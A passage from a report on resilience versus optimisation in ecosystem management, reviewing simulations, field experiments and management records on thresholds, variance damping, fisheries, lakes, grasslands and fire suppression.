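*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) simulates a polluted lake, a harvested fish population and a rangeland grazed by cattle. In each model, a manager tries to steady conditions over two to four years by making adjustments based on a weighted average of past years. The paper compares the results with runs in which nobody damps the variance.

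The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Without random shocks, the lake stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter it each year. Between 1.47 and 1.84 grams, phosphorus cycles between the sediment and the water. Above 1.84 grams, the lake settles into a turbid state with algal blooms. A sewage plant manager counters recent shocks by briefly releasing slightly more or less phosphorus, without changing the underlying load. This reduces the variance of fluctuations shorter than about six years but increases that of longer ones. As a result, the lake leaves the clear state at a lower phosphorus load than it would without these adjustments.

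Carpenter and colleagues ran two versions of the fishery model. In one, the manager smooths the environmental shocks, which would rarely be possible at sea. In the other, the manager adjusts the catch each year to keep it steady. Both kinds of smoothing increased slow variance and made the population collapse at a lower harvest rate. But steadying the catch also raised the average catch slightly, so the earlier collapse there has two causes, slower fluctuations and heavier fishing. The version with smoothed shocks and the lake model are cleaner evidence for the effect of variance alone.

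The simulated rangeland has two stable states, one with plenty of grass and one with only woody plants. Its manager smooths year-to-year changes in the grass by burning, cutting or poisoning the woody plants. Without this smoothing, the grass declines gently as ranchers add cattle. Smoothing makes it collapse at a lower cattle density. Carpenter and colleagues also tried the opposite policy of damping slow fluctuations and accepting larger fast ones. Under that policy, the grass stayed abundant at every cattle density they tried.

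A simplified fish stock shows why slow fluctuations are more dangerous. Suppose the stock closes 20% of the gap to its resting level each year, so that its deviation from that level follows

x(t + 1) = 0.8x(t) + shock

If shocks of +10 and −10 tonnes alternate, each undoes most of the last, and the stock stays within about 6 tonnes of its resting level. If every shock is −10 tonnes, the losses accumulate and the stock falls towards 50 tonnes below that level. Smoothing the shocks with the 0.6 rule from the previous section shrinks alternating shocks from 10 tonnes to 4 but enlarges sustained ones from 10 to 16. Alternating shocks then move the stock by only about 2 tonnes, but a run of bad years pushes it towards 80 tonnes below its resting level. If the threshold is 60 tonnes below that level, the seventh bad year in a row takes the stock past it, whereas without smoothing the stock would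 not reach the threshold after any number of such years.

These simulations support the central step in Holling and Meffe's account, that reducing variation can reduce resilience, but only for one kind of variation and one kind of control. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they used a limited family of models, and no theory of nonlinear systems is as complete as Bode's result for linear ones. Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, point out that several mathematical structures can produce a tipping point, so a result from one may not apply to another. However, *Should I stay or should I go?* describes a similar trade-off in an unrelated model of human foragers who move between two habitats, where reducing variance also shrinks the safe operating space.

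### Optimal, sustainable and safe policies

The managers in those simulations follow a fixed smoothing rule without checking whether a better one exists. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2018), in *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe*, examined a manager who does optimise. In their model, the environment is either prosperous or degraded, and each year the manager chooses whether to put high or low pressure on it.

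In the prosperous state, high pressure yields a high reward, set here at 1, but has a probability δ of causing a collapse, in which case that year's reward is zero. Low pressure yields a smaller reward and carries no risk. In the degraded state, the reward is always zero, and the environment recovers with probability ρ each year if the manager keeps the pressure low but never recovers under high pressure. Each year's reward has γ times the weight of the previous year's, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

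Barfuss and colleagues compared two policies. The risky policy applies high pressure whenever the environment is prosperous, and the cautious policy always applies low pressure. They judged each policy by three standards:

- A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value, meaning the expected weighted average of all future rewards.
- It is sustainable if its value stays above a chosen minimum in every state the manager eventually visits.
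- It is safe if the environment eventually stays in the prosperous state.

The cautious policy's value in the prosperous state is simply the low reward. The risky policy's value there is

(1 − δ)(1 − γ(1 − ρ)) / (1 − γ(1 − δ − ρ))

and its value just after a collapse is

(1 − δ)ργ / (1 − γ(1 − δ − ρ))

The optimal policy is neither sustainable nor safe when the first of these values exceeds the low reward and the second falls below the minimum. This happens when collapse is unlikely in any one year, recovery is slow and the manager discounts the future. The policy is still optimal because its gains come early and the manager gives little weight to the later losses.

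Barfuss and colleagues estimated δ and ρ from the times that real systems typically take to collapse and recover. The table applies their formulas to these times, with a discount factor of 0.97, a low reward of 0.5 and a minimum of 0.3, which are the midpoints of the ranges they considered.

| System | Time to collapse | Time to recover | Value of risky policy while prosperous | Value of risky policy after collapse | Optimal policy |
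|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 100 years | 300 years | 0.77 | 0.07 | risky |
| Fishery | 20 years | 50 years | 0.49 | 0.19 | cautious, narrowly |
| Climate, slow collapse | 50 years | effectively never | 0.60 | 0 | risky |
| Climate, fast collapse | 20 years | effectively never | 0.38 | 0 | cautious |

Barfuss and colleagues found that the risky policy is optimal for farmland, even though it leaves the soil degraded about three-quarters of the time in the long run. This held across most of the ranges of values they tried. Their results for fisheries were unclear, and the climate lay close to the boundary between the two policies. They present these applications as illustrations, since modelling the climate as a single switch between two states greatly simplifies it.

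The manager in this model knows the probabilities of collapse and recovery exactly and makes no mistakes, so the bad outcome on farmland comes from the manager's objective. Lowering the discount rate from about 3% a year to below 0.7% would make the cautious policy optimal there.

Removing discounting does not always make the optimal policy safe. If the chance of collapse is 5% a year and the chance of recovery is 20%, the risky policy leaves the environment degraded one year in five but still earns an average of 0.76 a year, against 0.5 for the cautious policy. Whether this is a failure depends on the harm that degradation does. A manager might reasonably accept one poor year in five from a pasture that always grows back, but not if each collapse kills people or wipes out a species. The objective would then have to include those losses.

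Barfuss and colleagues also varied all the parameters evenly between 0 and 1. The three standards agreed in about 45% of cases, with a policy meeting either all of them or none. Where they disagreed, the most common combination was an optimal policy that was neither sustainable nor safe. These shares don't estimate how often the standards conflict in real systems, because half of the managers in this sample value next year's reward at less than half of this year's, a far steeper discount than any real agency uses. The safety standard also rules out any chance of collapse, however small, so the risky policy fails it by definition.

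### The decision analysts' reply

Decision analysts respond to results like these as they did to the fixed quota, by asking for a better objective and a better model. They want the agency to account for irreversible losses, alternative stable states, and uncertainty about both the system's present state and how it works. A policy that is optimal once these are included can itself protect resilience. They also argue that even an agency that cares only about resilience needs a way to compare its options, and they complain that the resilience school gives it little practical help.

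*Decision analysis through the lens of resilience thinking* (Johnson and Williams 2016) describes the goal of resilience-based management as maintaining a system's capacity to provide the goods and services people want during gradual change and unexpected shocks. An agency could adopt that capacity as its objective and optimise for it. *Integrating resilience thinking and optimisation for conservation* (2009) instead proposes placing optimisation inside a resilience framework, so that conservationists get lasting results and spend scarce money rationally and transparently.

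Models with a known threshold partly support the reply. In *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025), a stock of fish or other wildlife reproduces well when it is above a known tipping point and poorly when it is below. The optimal policy can keep the stock above the tipping point, or cut the harvest severely to restore a depleted stock. But the planner may also choose to push a healthy stock below the tipping point. If the stock has already fallen far enough, leaving it in its poor state is optimal because the harvest lost during recovery would be worth more than the recovery itself.

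*Shallow lake economics run deep* (Wagener, 2014) describes a single planner who weighs the benefits of farming against the damage from its pollution. If farming is valuable enough compared with clear water, the best plan may include a turbid lake. Including the threshold between clear and turbid water in the model makes the planner account for the damage from crossing it, but the planner may still choose to cross it. An ecologist who thinks the lake should stay clear regardless disagrees with the planner about values, and a better model would not settle that disagreement.

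### When the threshold is unknown

Managers seldom know where a threshold lies. The fishery from the earlier sections, with r = 0.4 a year and K = 1,000 tonnes, illustrates how an agency might optimise without that knowledge. Suppose the agency must choose one stock size and hold it permanently. As before, the steady catch peaks at 100 tonnes a year, from a stock of 500 tonnes. There may also be a threshold between 300 and 600 tonnes, with every position equally likely, and a stock held below it collapses and yields nothing thereafter. The agency maximises its expected yearly catch, without discounting.

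| Probability the agency gives to a threshold existing | Stock it chooses | Yearly catch if the stock survives | Chance of collapse if there is a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 33% |
| 1% | about 504 tonnes | about 100 tonnes | 32% |
| 10% | about 542 tonnes | about 99 tonnes | 19% |
| 25% or more | 600 tonnes | 96 tonnes | 0 |

An agency that puts the probability of a threshold at 25% or more avoids the whole range in which it might lie, and gives up only 4% of the maximum catch. This is the decision analysts' most persuasive reply, because maximising the expected catch produces a cautious policy without a separate rule about resilience. An agency that puts the probability at 1% fishes almost as if there were no threshold. If there is one, that agency runs nearly the same risk as an agency that left the threshold out of its model.

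The quality of the optimal policy therefore depends on a probability that the agency may have no good way to estimate. Collecting more data may not help. If an agency has never let the stock fall below 600 tonnes, it has no observations from the range where the threshold might be, and models with and without a threshold fit its records equally well. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) analyses this difficulty for a manager who draws on a reserve with a tipping point at an unknown level. The manager learns about the tipping point only when the reserve reaches a new minimum, which is also the only time he risks crossing it. Random shocks can also push the reserve to a new minimum.

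This is also a problem for the resilience school, because adaptive management relies on experiments, and an experiment that locates a threshold by crossing it may destroy the resource. An agency can risk losing one of many similar lakes, but not its only large fishery. Carpenter and colleagues argue that observing natural variation is a safer way to learn how a system behaves under different conditions. They also argue that variance tends to rise as a system approaches a threshold, so a manager who damps it may suppress a possible warning. They draw both arguments from other research and did not test them in their simulations.

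### When the threshold is missing from the model

If a manager optimises harvests using a model without a tipping point, the resulting policy will not account for one. *Avoiding tipping points in fisheries management through Gaussian Process Dynamic Programming* (2014) examines this problem in simulated fisheries, where the manager has limited data and does not know the true equations. Policies based on models that underestimated the risk of a tipping point performed poorly. The paper proposes using a Gaussian process instead, a statistical method that fits a flexible curve to the data and becomes less certain where observations are scarce. Harvest policies based on it performed close to the best possible. The manager still optimises, but with a model that includes uncertainty about stock sizes not yet observed.

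That method can allow for an unfamiliar growth curve, but the manager still has to decide what to measure. Carpenter and colleagues cite the Goulburn-Broken catchment in Australia, where farmers specialised in high-value irrigated crops and coped well with changes in weather and crop prices. But this standardised farming also made the groundwater salty and brought the region close to a threshold. Better forecasts of weather and prices would not have revealed the danger in the groundwater.

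The threshold may also lie outside the area an agency manages. *Structural controllability and management of cascading regime shifts* (2025) examines networks in which a shift in one ecosystem can trigger one in another, perhaps far away. Managing one region optimally may then fail to protect it. The local agency could include the distant ecosystem in its model, but it would still need the cooperation of whoever manages that ecosystem, and some managers may have more power than others.

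These cases do not refute the decision analysts, who can always say that the agency should have used a better model. But the agency has to act before it learns what its model omitted, so this reply is useful only if the agency's methods lead it to suspect an omission in time.

### Safe operating space as a management rule

One response is to keep the system inside a safe operating space, with its boundary at the cautious end of the range where a threshold might lie. Carpenter and colleagues stress that the rule sets no target for the average or variance of anything inside the boundary. In the fishery example, the agency would keep the stock above 600 tonnes and otherwise let it vary.

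This agency needs to know the upper end of the uncertain range, but not the probability that a threshold exists. Its policy matches the optimal one in the table when that probability is at least 25%. When the probability is lower, the agency gives up catch that a maximiser would take, though only 4 tonnes a year here. If the true threshold is at 650 tonnes, both policies fail. If the stock varies randomly by 50 tonnes either way, the agency must aim for about 650 tonnes to stay above 600, and the catch falls to about 91 tonnes a year.

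A simple harvest rule can have a similar effect. *Pretty darn good control* (2023) includes a cautious policy that sets the fishing rate at 80% of the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In this fishery, the boats would take 16% of the stock each year instead of 20%, and the stock would settle at 600 tonnes, with a catch of 96 tonnes a year.

Barfuss and colleagues suggest combining the approaches through constrained optimisation, in which the manager looks for the most rewarding policy among those that are safe and sustainable. Such a policy may not exist. In their model, the cautious policy is safe but not sustainable if the low reward is below the minimum that people need. For example, a village might be unable to feed itself on the catch that a safe stock allows, and drawing the boundary more carefully would not help it.

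The boundary can also move. In the simulations by Carpenter and colleagues, reducing year-to-year variation made the systems collapse at lower nutrient loads, harvests and cattle densities, so a manager who treats the boundary as fixed and then reduces variation within it may end up crossing it.

Delays cause another problem. Eppinga, Pérez-Cárdenas and colleagues (2025) explored it in *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space*, using a model of people who harvest trees. Other species live among the trees and provide services people depend on. When the trees disappear, these species die out gradually over decades or centuries, so the loss of their services is also delayed.

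In the model, the decline in services is only a weak early signal that trees are running out. With the model's parameter values, a region with all its trees eventually supports about 833 species, and one with half its trees about 714. Services level off when species are plentiful, so losing half the trees reduces services by less than 2%, even after all the resulting extinctions. Losing nine-tenths of the trees reduces them by about 14%. The human population depends on these services, so it stays large and keeps cutting trees as they run out.

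Eppinga and colleagues compared this model with a simpler one in which people respond directly to the number of trees. The link through other species created a tipping point that the simpler model lacked. With this link, the system could last at fewer combinations of tree growth and harvesting, and at each of those it settled into a lasting state from a smaller range of starting conditions. In some runs the population, trees and species hardly changed for a long time and then collapsed without any recent shock. In another, the trees and species partly recovered after a sudden loss of forest before the whole system collapsed.

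An agency that set its boundary based on recent stability would have been wrong in these runs. Collapse might be easier in the model than in practice, because the model's people cannot import timber, change how they harvest or agree to limit harvests. Eppinga and colleagues acknowledge these limitations, and note that imports can also spread a collapse from one region to another.

### Control that aims at recovery

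The resilience school's warnings mostly concern control that steadies output. A manager can instead direct control at the threshold itself. Gordillo and Greenwood (2026), in *Designing a Resilient Allee-Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model*, simulated a species that struggles when it becomes rare, for instance because its members cannot find mates. Its population x, in scaled units, follows

dx/dt = x²(1 − x) − ρx

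together with random births and deaths. Here ρ measures how harsh the environment is, and it fluctuates around 0.247. At exactly that value the population has a stable level of about 0.55 and a threshold at about 0.45, below which it dies out. If ρ stays above 0.25, the stable level disappears and only extinction remains.

Without control, 2,630 of 5,000 simulated populations went extinct within the period studied. Gordillo and Greenwood then added a controller that observes the population and the environment and pushes the population back towards its stable level, as conservationists might by providing food or moving animals in. With the controller, none of 5,000 populations went extinct in the same period. The result was the same when the controller could also improve the environment.

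This controller suppresses variation much more tightly than the managers in the simulations by Carpenter and colleagues, yet it prevents collapse, because it responds to how far the population currently is from the stable level and changes the forces acting on the population. The version that also controls the environment removes the threshold while it operates. These results count against any general claim that suppressing variation makes a system fragile, and they fit Holling's example of warm-blooded animals.

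Gordillo and Greenwood also propose a lighter version that leaves the population alone until it falls to a set level, helps it back towards the stable level and then stops. In their simulations, the population spent much longer near its stable level between interventions than under control. Such a policy allows ordinary variation and intervenes only when extinction threatens, so both the resilience school and the decision analysts could accept it.

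Conservationists would find this control much harder to carry out. The controller in the model has the equations and exact measurements of the population and the environment, and it acts at once. Gordillo and Greenwood do not address how to carry out the control in practice. A survey that overestimated the population could delay the response until too few animals were left to save. The threshold would also return if a government stopped paying for the programme, the kind of dependence Holling and Meffe warned about.

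Managers of large areas must also decide where to act. *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world* (2026) considers landscapes that can tip piece by piece, and uses optimisation to place limited interventions where they delay the tipping point. Most earlier research on such systems examined how they tip, and only a few studies had explored how to intervene.

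## Experiments on lakes, populations, grasslands and forests

Simulations can show how control might push a lake or a fish stock over a threshold, but only experiments can show whether real systems have such thresholds. The case for managing for resilience depends on three testable claims: that thresholds exist, that variation or diversity helps a system stay away from them, and that removing disturbance does harm. Ecologists have mostly tested these claims separately, in settings ranging from glass tubes of mites to whole lakes.

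### Tests for alternative stable states

A lake that suddenly turns green may have crossed a threshold, but it may also be responding steeply and reversibly to phosphorus, or be partway through a long cycle. Some ecologists cited abrupt changes in the northern Pacific as shifts between stable states, until longer records suggested a regular cycle. Researchers have to manipulate the system to rule out the alternatives to a threshold.

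Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, reviewed 35 experiments that tested for such states. They counted a result only if the contrasting states lasted for at least one full turnover, meaning that every original resident, even of the longest-lived species, had time to die and be replaced. Fourteen of the experiments were not valid tests, mostly because they were too short.

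| What the researchers did | Found alternative states | Found none | Unfit as a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised an outside condition slowly, then lowered it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Disturbed the system and waited for it to recover | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Started similar units with different mixtures of species | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Treated similar units alike and watched for chance differences | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Thirteen of the 21 conclusive experiments (62%) found alternative stable states. In one, arctic salt marsh did not recover after geese had grazed it heavily. In another, pond communities settled into different states depending on the initial ratio of predators to prey, but only when the ponds were moderately productive. Testing only very poor or very rich ponds would have suggested that there was no threshold. The most complete test, which varies an outside condition in both directions and looks for hysteresis,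 had worked only once, with baker's yeast.

Among the conclusive experiments, alternative states appeared in ten of 12 in the laboratory but only three of nine in the field. If the setting made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. Schröder and colleagues consider several explanations. Field experiments are harder to carry out, and laboratories mostly use small species that breed quickly. Laboratories also exclude weather and other outside variation, which may prevent separate stable states from forming in nature. If the last explanation is right, thresholds are less common in managed ecosystems than the laboratory results suggest.

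A more recent experiment grew alfalfa in a flume, a channel with controlled water flow, to imitate a floodplain. *Biogeomorphic feedback between plant growth and flooding causes alternative stable states* reports that seedlings survived only if they had grown enough to withstand a flood of that size. After repeated flooding and seeding, the amount of vegetation tended towards either a high or a low value. Two stable states would produce this pattern, but a steep, reversible response can too, so the pattern is weaker evidence of two stable states than a failure to recover would be.

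### Early warnings in whole lakes

Theory predicts that managers will have some warning before a system reaches a threshold, because a system near one recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down, and it appears in the equation from the opening section, dx/dt = μ + x − x³. A small deviation from the lower stable state shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1. Under repeated random shocks of constant strength, the variance of the system's small fluctuations is inversely proportional to that rate.

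| Outside condition μ | Distance to threshold | Recovery rate | Variance, relative to μ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.19 | about 10 |

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, looked for these signs in a real lake. Small fish that eat plankton dominated Peter Lake, which held only 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 42 more over two summers. They expected the bass and their young to eat the small fish, allowing larger zooplankton to multiply and graze on the algae. A neighbouring lake, already dominated by bass, served as a reference. Floating sensors in both lakes measured chlorophyll, the green pigment in algae, every five minutes.

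By late summer of the third year, Peter Lake and the reference lake had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of zooplankton and chlorophyll. The warning signs had appeared more than a year earlier. Chlorophyll in Peter Lake varied more than in the reference lake, its recovery rate fell close to zero at times, and more of its variance came from slow fluctuations.

These signs appeared after the food web had begun to reorganise but before the shift was complete. Carpenter and colleagues did not remove the bass to see whether the lake would go back, so the experiment does not establish that the lake has two stable states. They describe their conditions as ideal for detecting a warning, with slow change, frequent measurements and an untouched lake for comparison. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter acknowledges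 that such intense monitoring may not be practical for every threatened ecosystem.

A later experiment tested whether managers could act on a warning in time. As the University of Virginia (2017) reported, a team led by Michael Pace gradually fertilised one lake, left a second alone and fertilised a third continuously. The team had decided in advance which statistical warnings would make them stop fertilising the first lake. The warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom, and the algae declined quickly once the team stopped. The third lake developed a large bloom.

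The experiment shows that a prompt response can reverse a bloom, but not that the lake was close to a threshold. A lake without a threshold would also clear when the fertiliser stopped. The researchers could cut off the nutrients at once, whereas an agency managing a lake downstream of farmland might need years. Pace said that reducing nutrients from the start would be better than relying on warnings.

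Measurements across a lake's surface may help warn of a bloom where long records are missing. In *Spatial early warning signals in a lake manipulation*, Butitta, Carpenter and colleagues (2017) found that the spatial pattern in a fertilised lake changed before a bloom, while an unfertilised lake showed no such change.

Not every shift gives this kind of warning. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, distinguish shifts caused by slow change in outside conditions from those caused by random shocks or by conditions that change too fast for the system to follow. Critical slowing down applies to the first kind. A single severe storm could push a lake over a threshold while its recovery rate was still high.

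### The dispute over pooled evidence

Individual experiments can show that thresholds exist, but not how often managers will meet them. In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge*, Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues (2020) addressed this question by combining 36 meta-analyses, each of which pools many studies of one kind of pressure, such as warming, fertiliser or species loss. Together these contained 4,601 comparisons between disturbed and undisturbed conditions.

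In 23 of the 36 meta-analyses, the response changed as the pressure increased. If many systems had crossed thresholds, the responses should also have become more varied above a certain pressure, or split into separate clusters. Variation changed significantly in eight meta-analyses, but only three fitted the pattern expected from a threshold: the effects of land use on mammals, of warming on corals and of fertiliser on microbial respiration. None of the 36 showed separate clusters. Hillebrand and colleagues concluded that gradual change with wide variation describes the data better than thresholds do, and that safe operating spaces are unlikely to be quantifiable.

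Their own simulations show why the data could hide thresholds. Suppose 100 lakes each lose 80% of their underwater plants on crossing a threshold, and the thresholds are spread evenly between phosphorus loads of 1 and 2 grams per square metre. The average loss then rises in a straight line over that range, even though each lake changes abruptly. At 1.5 grams, the lakes form two clusters, half with no loss and half with an 80% loss. But if the lakes also differ in how much they lose, and the measurements contain random error, the clusters merge. In the simulations, even moderate noise made the test for clusters almost useless. The pooled comparisons also cannot detect hysteresis, because they measure the effect of applying a pressure, not of removing it.

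Ecologists who defend the idea of thresholds replied that the pooled analysis does not overturn the evidence from particular ecosystems. They also argued that people can act on a threshold without knowing exactly where it is. In behavioural experiments, people harvesting a shared resource avoided crossing a threshold once they knew one existed. Finally, a safe operating space need not depend on a threshold. A government can set the boundary at the greatest harm it is willing to accept, and the pooled data could help it decide where that boundary lies.

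Hillebrand favours caution for a different reason. In *Are tipping points suitable concepts for developing environmental policies?* (2020), a notice from the German science news service idw, he warns that people who wait for a clear tipping point may overlook small losses that add up. Each generation may then accept a poorer ecosystem as normal. A boundary drawn just short of a supposed threshold could make this worse by leading people to assume that everything inside it is harmless.

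Hillebrand later joined researchers from Stockholm, a centre of the resilience school, to examine why the dispute persisted. Their paper, *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy* (Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes between collecting examples that support a theory and finding what share of all relevant cases support it. Ecologists have done much more of the first, partly because journals prefer clear positive results. Two teams can also both be right when they reach opposite conclusions about different ecosystems.

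The proportion matters to an agency that wants to optimise. In the fishery from the previous section, the best stock to hold depended on the probability that a threshold existed somewhere between 300 and 600 tonnes. Three of nine field experiments found alternative states, and an agency using that proportion would put the probability at 33% and hold 600 tonnes. Three of 36 meta-analyses fitted a threshold, and an agency using that proportion would put the probability at 8% and hold about 535 tonnes. Neither figure is a fair estimate for a particular fish stock, since researchers chose the systems in the field experiments partly because they expected thresholds there, and the method used in the meta-analyses misses many thresholds that exist.

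### Variation and harvested populations

There is less evidence that variation protects a system. For *Harvested populations are more variable only in more variable environments* (2016), Cameron, O'Sullivan and colleagues kept 42 populations of soil mites in glass tubes for 102 weeks, or about 20 generations. All received the same average amount of food, but some received it at a constant rate, some at random and some in a 28-day cycle of scarcity and plenty. They left some populations alone and removed 40% of the adults each week from others, close to the most they expected the mites to sustain.

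The table gives the results for adults in weeks 60 to 80. Variation here means the standard deviation of their numbers divided by the mean.

| Food supply | Variation without harvesting | Effect of harvesting on variation | Effect of harvesting on number of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.20 | no significant change | no significant change |
| Random | 0.34 | no significant change | −14% |
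| 28-day cycle | 0.46 | +33% | −19% |

Cameron and colleagues suggest that harvesting leaves a younger population, which overreacts when food becomes scarce or plentiful. With a constant food supply, the same change in age had little effect on how much the population varied. When the food supply varied at random, harvesting made populations more variable only towards the end of the experiment, so this result is less clear than the paper's title implies.

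For some of the populations on random food, the researchers instead removed every adult above 173 each week, and took none if there were fewer. This made adult numbers about 23% less variable than in unharvested populations. But the catch was about 23% smaller than under the 40% rule, and roughly three times as variable. As in the fishery in the opening section, steadying the population made the catch vary more. The rule is supposed to be cautious, but it left fewer adults than the 40% rule did, probably because the researchers removed too many in the first weeks, when the tubes were crowded.

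Harvested mites did best in this experiment when their food never varied, which shows that variation can make harvesting more disruptive. Although this appears to count against the resilience school, the experiment did not test Holling's claim that a system protected from variation copes badly with a later shock, because nobody starved the mites on constant food to see whether they would collapse.

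Outside variation can also steady a population that cycles by itself. Kortessis, Ponciano and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing environmental fluctuations can dampen variability of endogenously cycling populations*, explain this with the Ricker model, a standard equation in fisheries:

N(next) = N e^(a − bN)

N is the number of animals, a sets how fast they multiply when scarce, and b sets how strongly crowding holds them back. With a = 2.2 and b = 0.022, the population alternates between about 50 and 150. It could also stay at 100, but that equilibrium is unstable. Deviations from it grow slowly, by about 20% per generation, so if a random shock pushes the population close to 100, it stays near there for many generations. Moderate shocks therefore reduce the overall variance. Kortessis and colleagues found signs of the same effect in laboratory data on flour beetles and in records of Canadian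 lynx. A manager who shielded such a population from random shocks could make its swings larger. The finding applies only to populations that generate their own cycles, and it concerns the size of those swings, not the distance to a threshold.

### Diversity in grasslands

Diversity has stronger experimental support than variation over time. *Biodiversity increases the resistance of ecosystem productivity to climate extremes* (Isbell et al., 2015) pooled 46 experiments on grassland plots planted with different numbers of species. During unusually wet or dry periods, productivity changed by about 50% in plots with one or two species, but by only about 25% in plots with 16 to 32.

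A year after each event, productivity had often returned to normal or risen above it, in both species-poor and species-rich plots. Diversity therefore increased resistance, meaning how little a system changes during a disturbance, but had no detectable effect on recovery. Isbell and colleagues call recovery "resilience", which corresponds to engineering resilience in this report. Earlier experiments had given mixed results on both resistance and recovery, and the larger sample helps to distinguish diversity's effects on each.

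Resistance could protect a grassland that has a threshold, because a grassland that loses half its plant growth in a drought may move closer to bare soil than one that loses a quarter. The experiments did not test this, since most plots recovered. They also compared plots planted with few or many species. Steady grazing might remove the drought-resistant species first or last, and the effect on resistance would depend on the order.

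### Thinning and burning in forests

The claim that removing disturbance does harm is hardest to test directly in forests, because keeping fire out may take decades to have an effect. Researchers have instead started with forests where people had long suppressed fire, and reintroduced fire or removed fuel by machine. The Fire and Fire Surrogate study, which began around 2000, did this at 12 sites across the United States. It compared untreated plots with plots that crews burned under controlled conditions, thinned mechanically, or both thinned and burned.

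*Forest restoration and fuels reduction work* (Stephens and colleagues, 2024) reports 20 years of results from treated and untreated forest plots at a site in California's northern Sierra Nevada. All three treatments left the plots much more resistant to wildfire than the untreated ones. The plots with prescribed fire had the least fuel on the ground and the lowest predicted fire severity. Thinning alone also led to low predicted severity, but only from about seven years after the first treatment. These predictions came from models of fire behaviour, not from wildfires in the plots.

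A meta-analysis by Davis and colleagues (2024) covered 40 studies of actual wildfires in conifer forests in the western United States. Prescribed burning, alone or after thinning, reduced the severity of later wildfires by roughly 60 to 70% compared with untreated areas. Thinning followed by burning the cut material in piles had a similar effect, while thinning alone reduced severity less. The benefit fell by more than half when the wildfire came over ten years after treatment. The locations of the wildfires were not randomised, so treated and untreated areas may have differed in other ways, but the effect is large and appeared in a range of forests and weather conditions.

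Both sides can use these results. They support the resilience school's claim that a forest without small fires becomes vulnerable to severe ones. But thinning a forest and burning the debris in piles gives much of the same protection without letting fire spread across the ground, which suggests that fuel matters more than natural variation itself. A decision analyst would compare the treatments by cost and effect and repeat the best one when its benefit fades. Fire may also have effects that machines can't reproduce, such as opening certain cones or clearing ground for seedlings. The comparison therefore depends on whether the manager wants only to prevent severe fires or also to preserve species that depend on fire.

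### Time, space and missing tests

Experiments on small organisms can cover many generations in a short time. The mites passed through 20 generations in two years, but trees that live for a century would need about 2,000 years to do the same. Even a single turnover, the minimum that Schröder and colleagues require, would take about 100 years. A 20-year forest trial can therefore measure fuel and fire damage, but it cannot establish whether a stand of pines and the shrubland that replaces it after a severe fire are alternative stable states. If natural populations are nearly always in transition, as Holling argued, managers may care more about slow, temporary changes than about the state a system would eventually reach.

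Small experiments can also make shifts look more abrupt than they would be in a large ecosystem. Conditions in a tube or tank are nearly uniform, whereas a lake has deep and shallow parts. As the water grows cloudier, plants die first in the deep parts, where there is least light. The lake as a whole may therefore change gradually, with less hysteresis than a tank, even if each patch of its bed has a threshold.

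Whole-lake experiments avoid this problem, but researchers can run very few of them. Peter Lake was compared with one reference lake. This comparison helps rule out weather as the cause of the changes, but it cannot show how other lakes would respond to the same number of bass.

None of these experiments tests the central step in Holling and Meffe's account, that control reduces variation and so makes a system easier to push over a threshold. Researchers could test this in a few dozen similar ponds with two known stable states, by holding the nutrient supply steady in half of them and letting it fluctuate around the same average in the rest. After many generations of plants and plankton, they would add the same large dose of phosphorus to every pond and count how many in each group turned turbid and stayed that way. The simulations by Carpenter, Brock and colleagues suggest also comparing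 ponds where the supply varies from week to week with ponds where it varies just as much but more slowly.

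## The record of managed forests, fisheries and floodplains

Most of the evidence on Holling and Meffe's thesis comes from forests, fisheries and rivers that agencies have managed for decades. Their histories cover larger areas and longer periods than any experiment could. But they rarely include a comparable system without the same management, and climate, markets and technology changed along with the management. A case therefore supports Holling and Meffe only if events followed the steps they describe and no rival explanation fits as well.

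### The thesis as a causal sequence

Cox turned the thesis into a sequence that researchers can check. He combined Holling and Meffe's paper with James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), on failed schemes of state planning, and a 2006 review by the anthropologist James Acheson. The sequence starts with a central authority that has power over a complex system, and experts who are confident they can plan it. They adopt a "technical fix", which treats the system as simple and usually aims at a single measurable output.

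An authority can cause trouble by removing variation that a system depends on, as Holling and Meffe describe, or by applying one rule everywhere, including places it suits badly. In either case, the authority may then become locked in, treating the symptoms with more fixes of the same kind. Scott gives the example of German foresters who replaced mixed woodland with a single species of conifer. They later put up nest boxes for the birds that had lost their hollow trees and brought in ants and spiders, but kept the single species.

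A case supports Holling and Meffe's thesis only if it shows that control reduced variation and that this loss made a later disturbance more harmful. Evidence that the agency then responded with more control would also support the lock-in path. A rule that merely fitted local conditions badly is not evidence for the thesis, because Holling and Meffe wrote little about the panacea path. In Bali, for example, advisers introduced new farming methods that clashed with the way local irrigation groups controlled pests.

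### Fire suppression in the western United States

In 1935 the US Forest Service ordered its crews to put out every new fire by 10 a.m. the next day. The agency began letting some fires burn in 1971 (Becker, Alonzo and colleagues, 2026, *The Trump administration upended how the West fights wildfires*). It abandoned the rule in 1978 (Colorado Politics, 2026, *Firefighters’ deaths prompt debate over 100% suppression wildfire strategy*). By then dead wood and undergrowth had built up in many forests.

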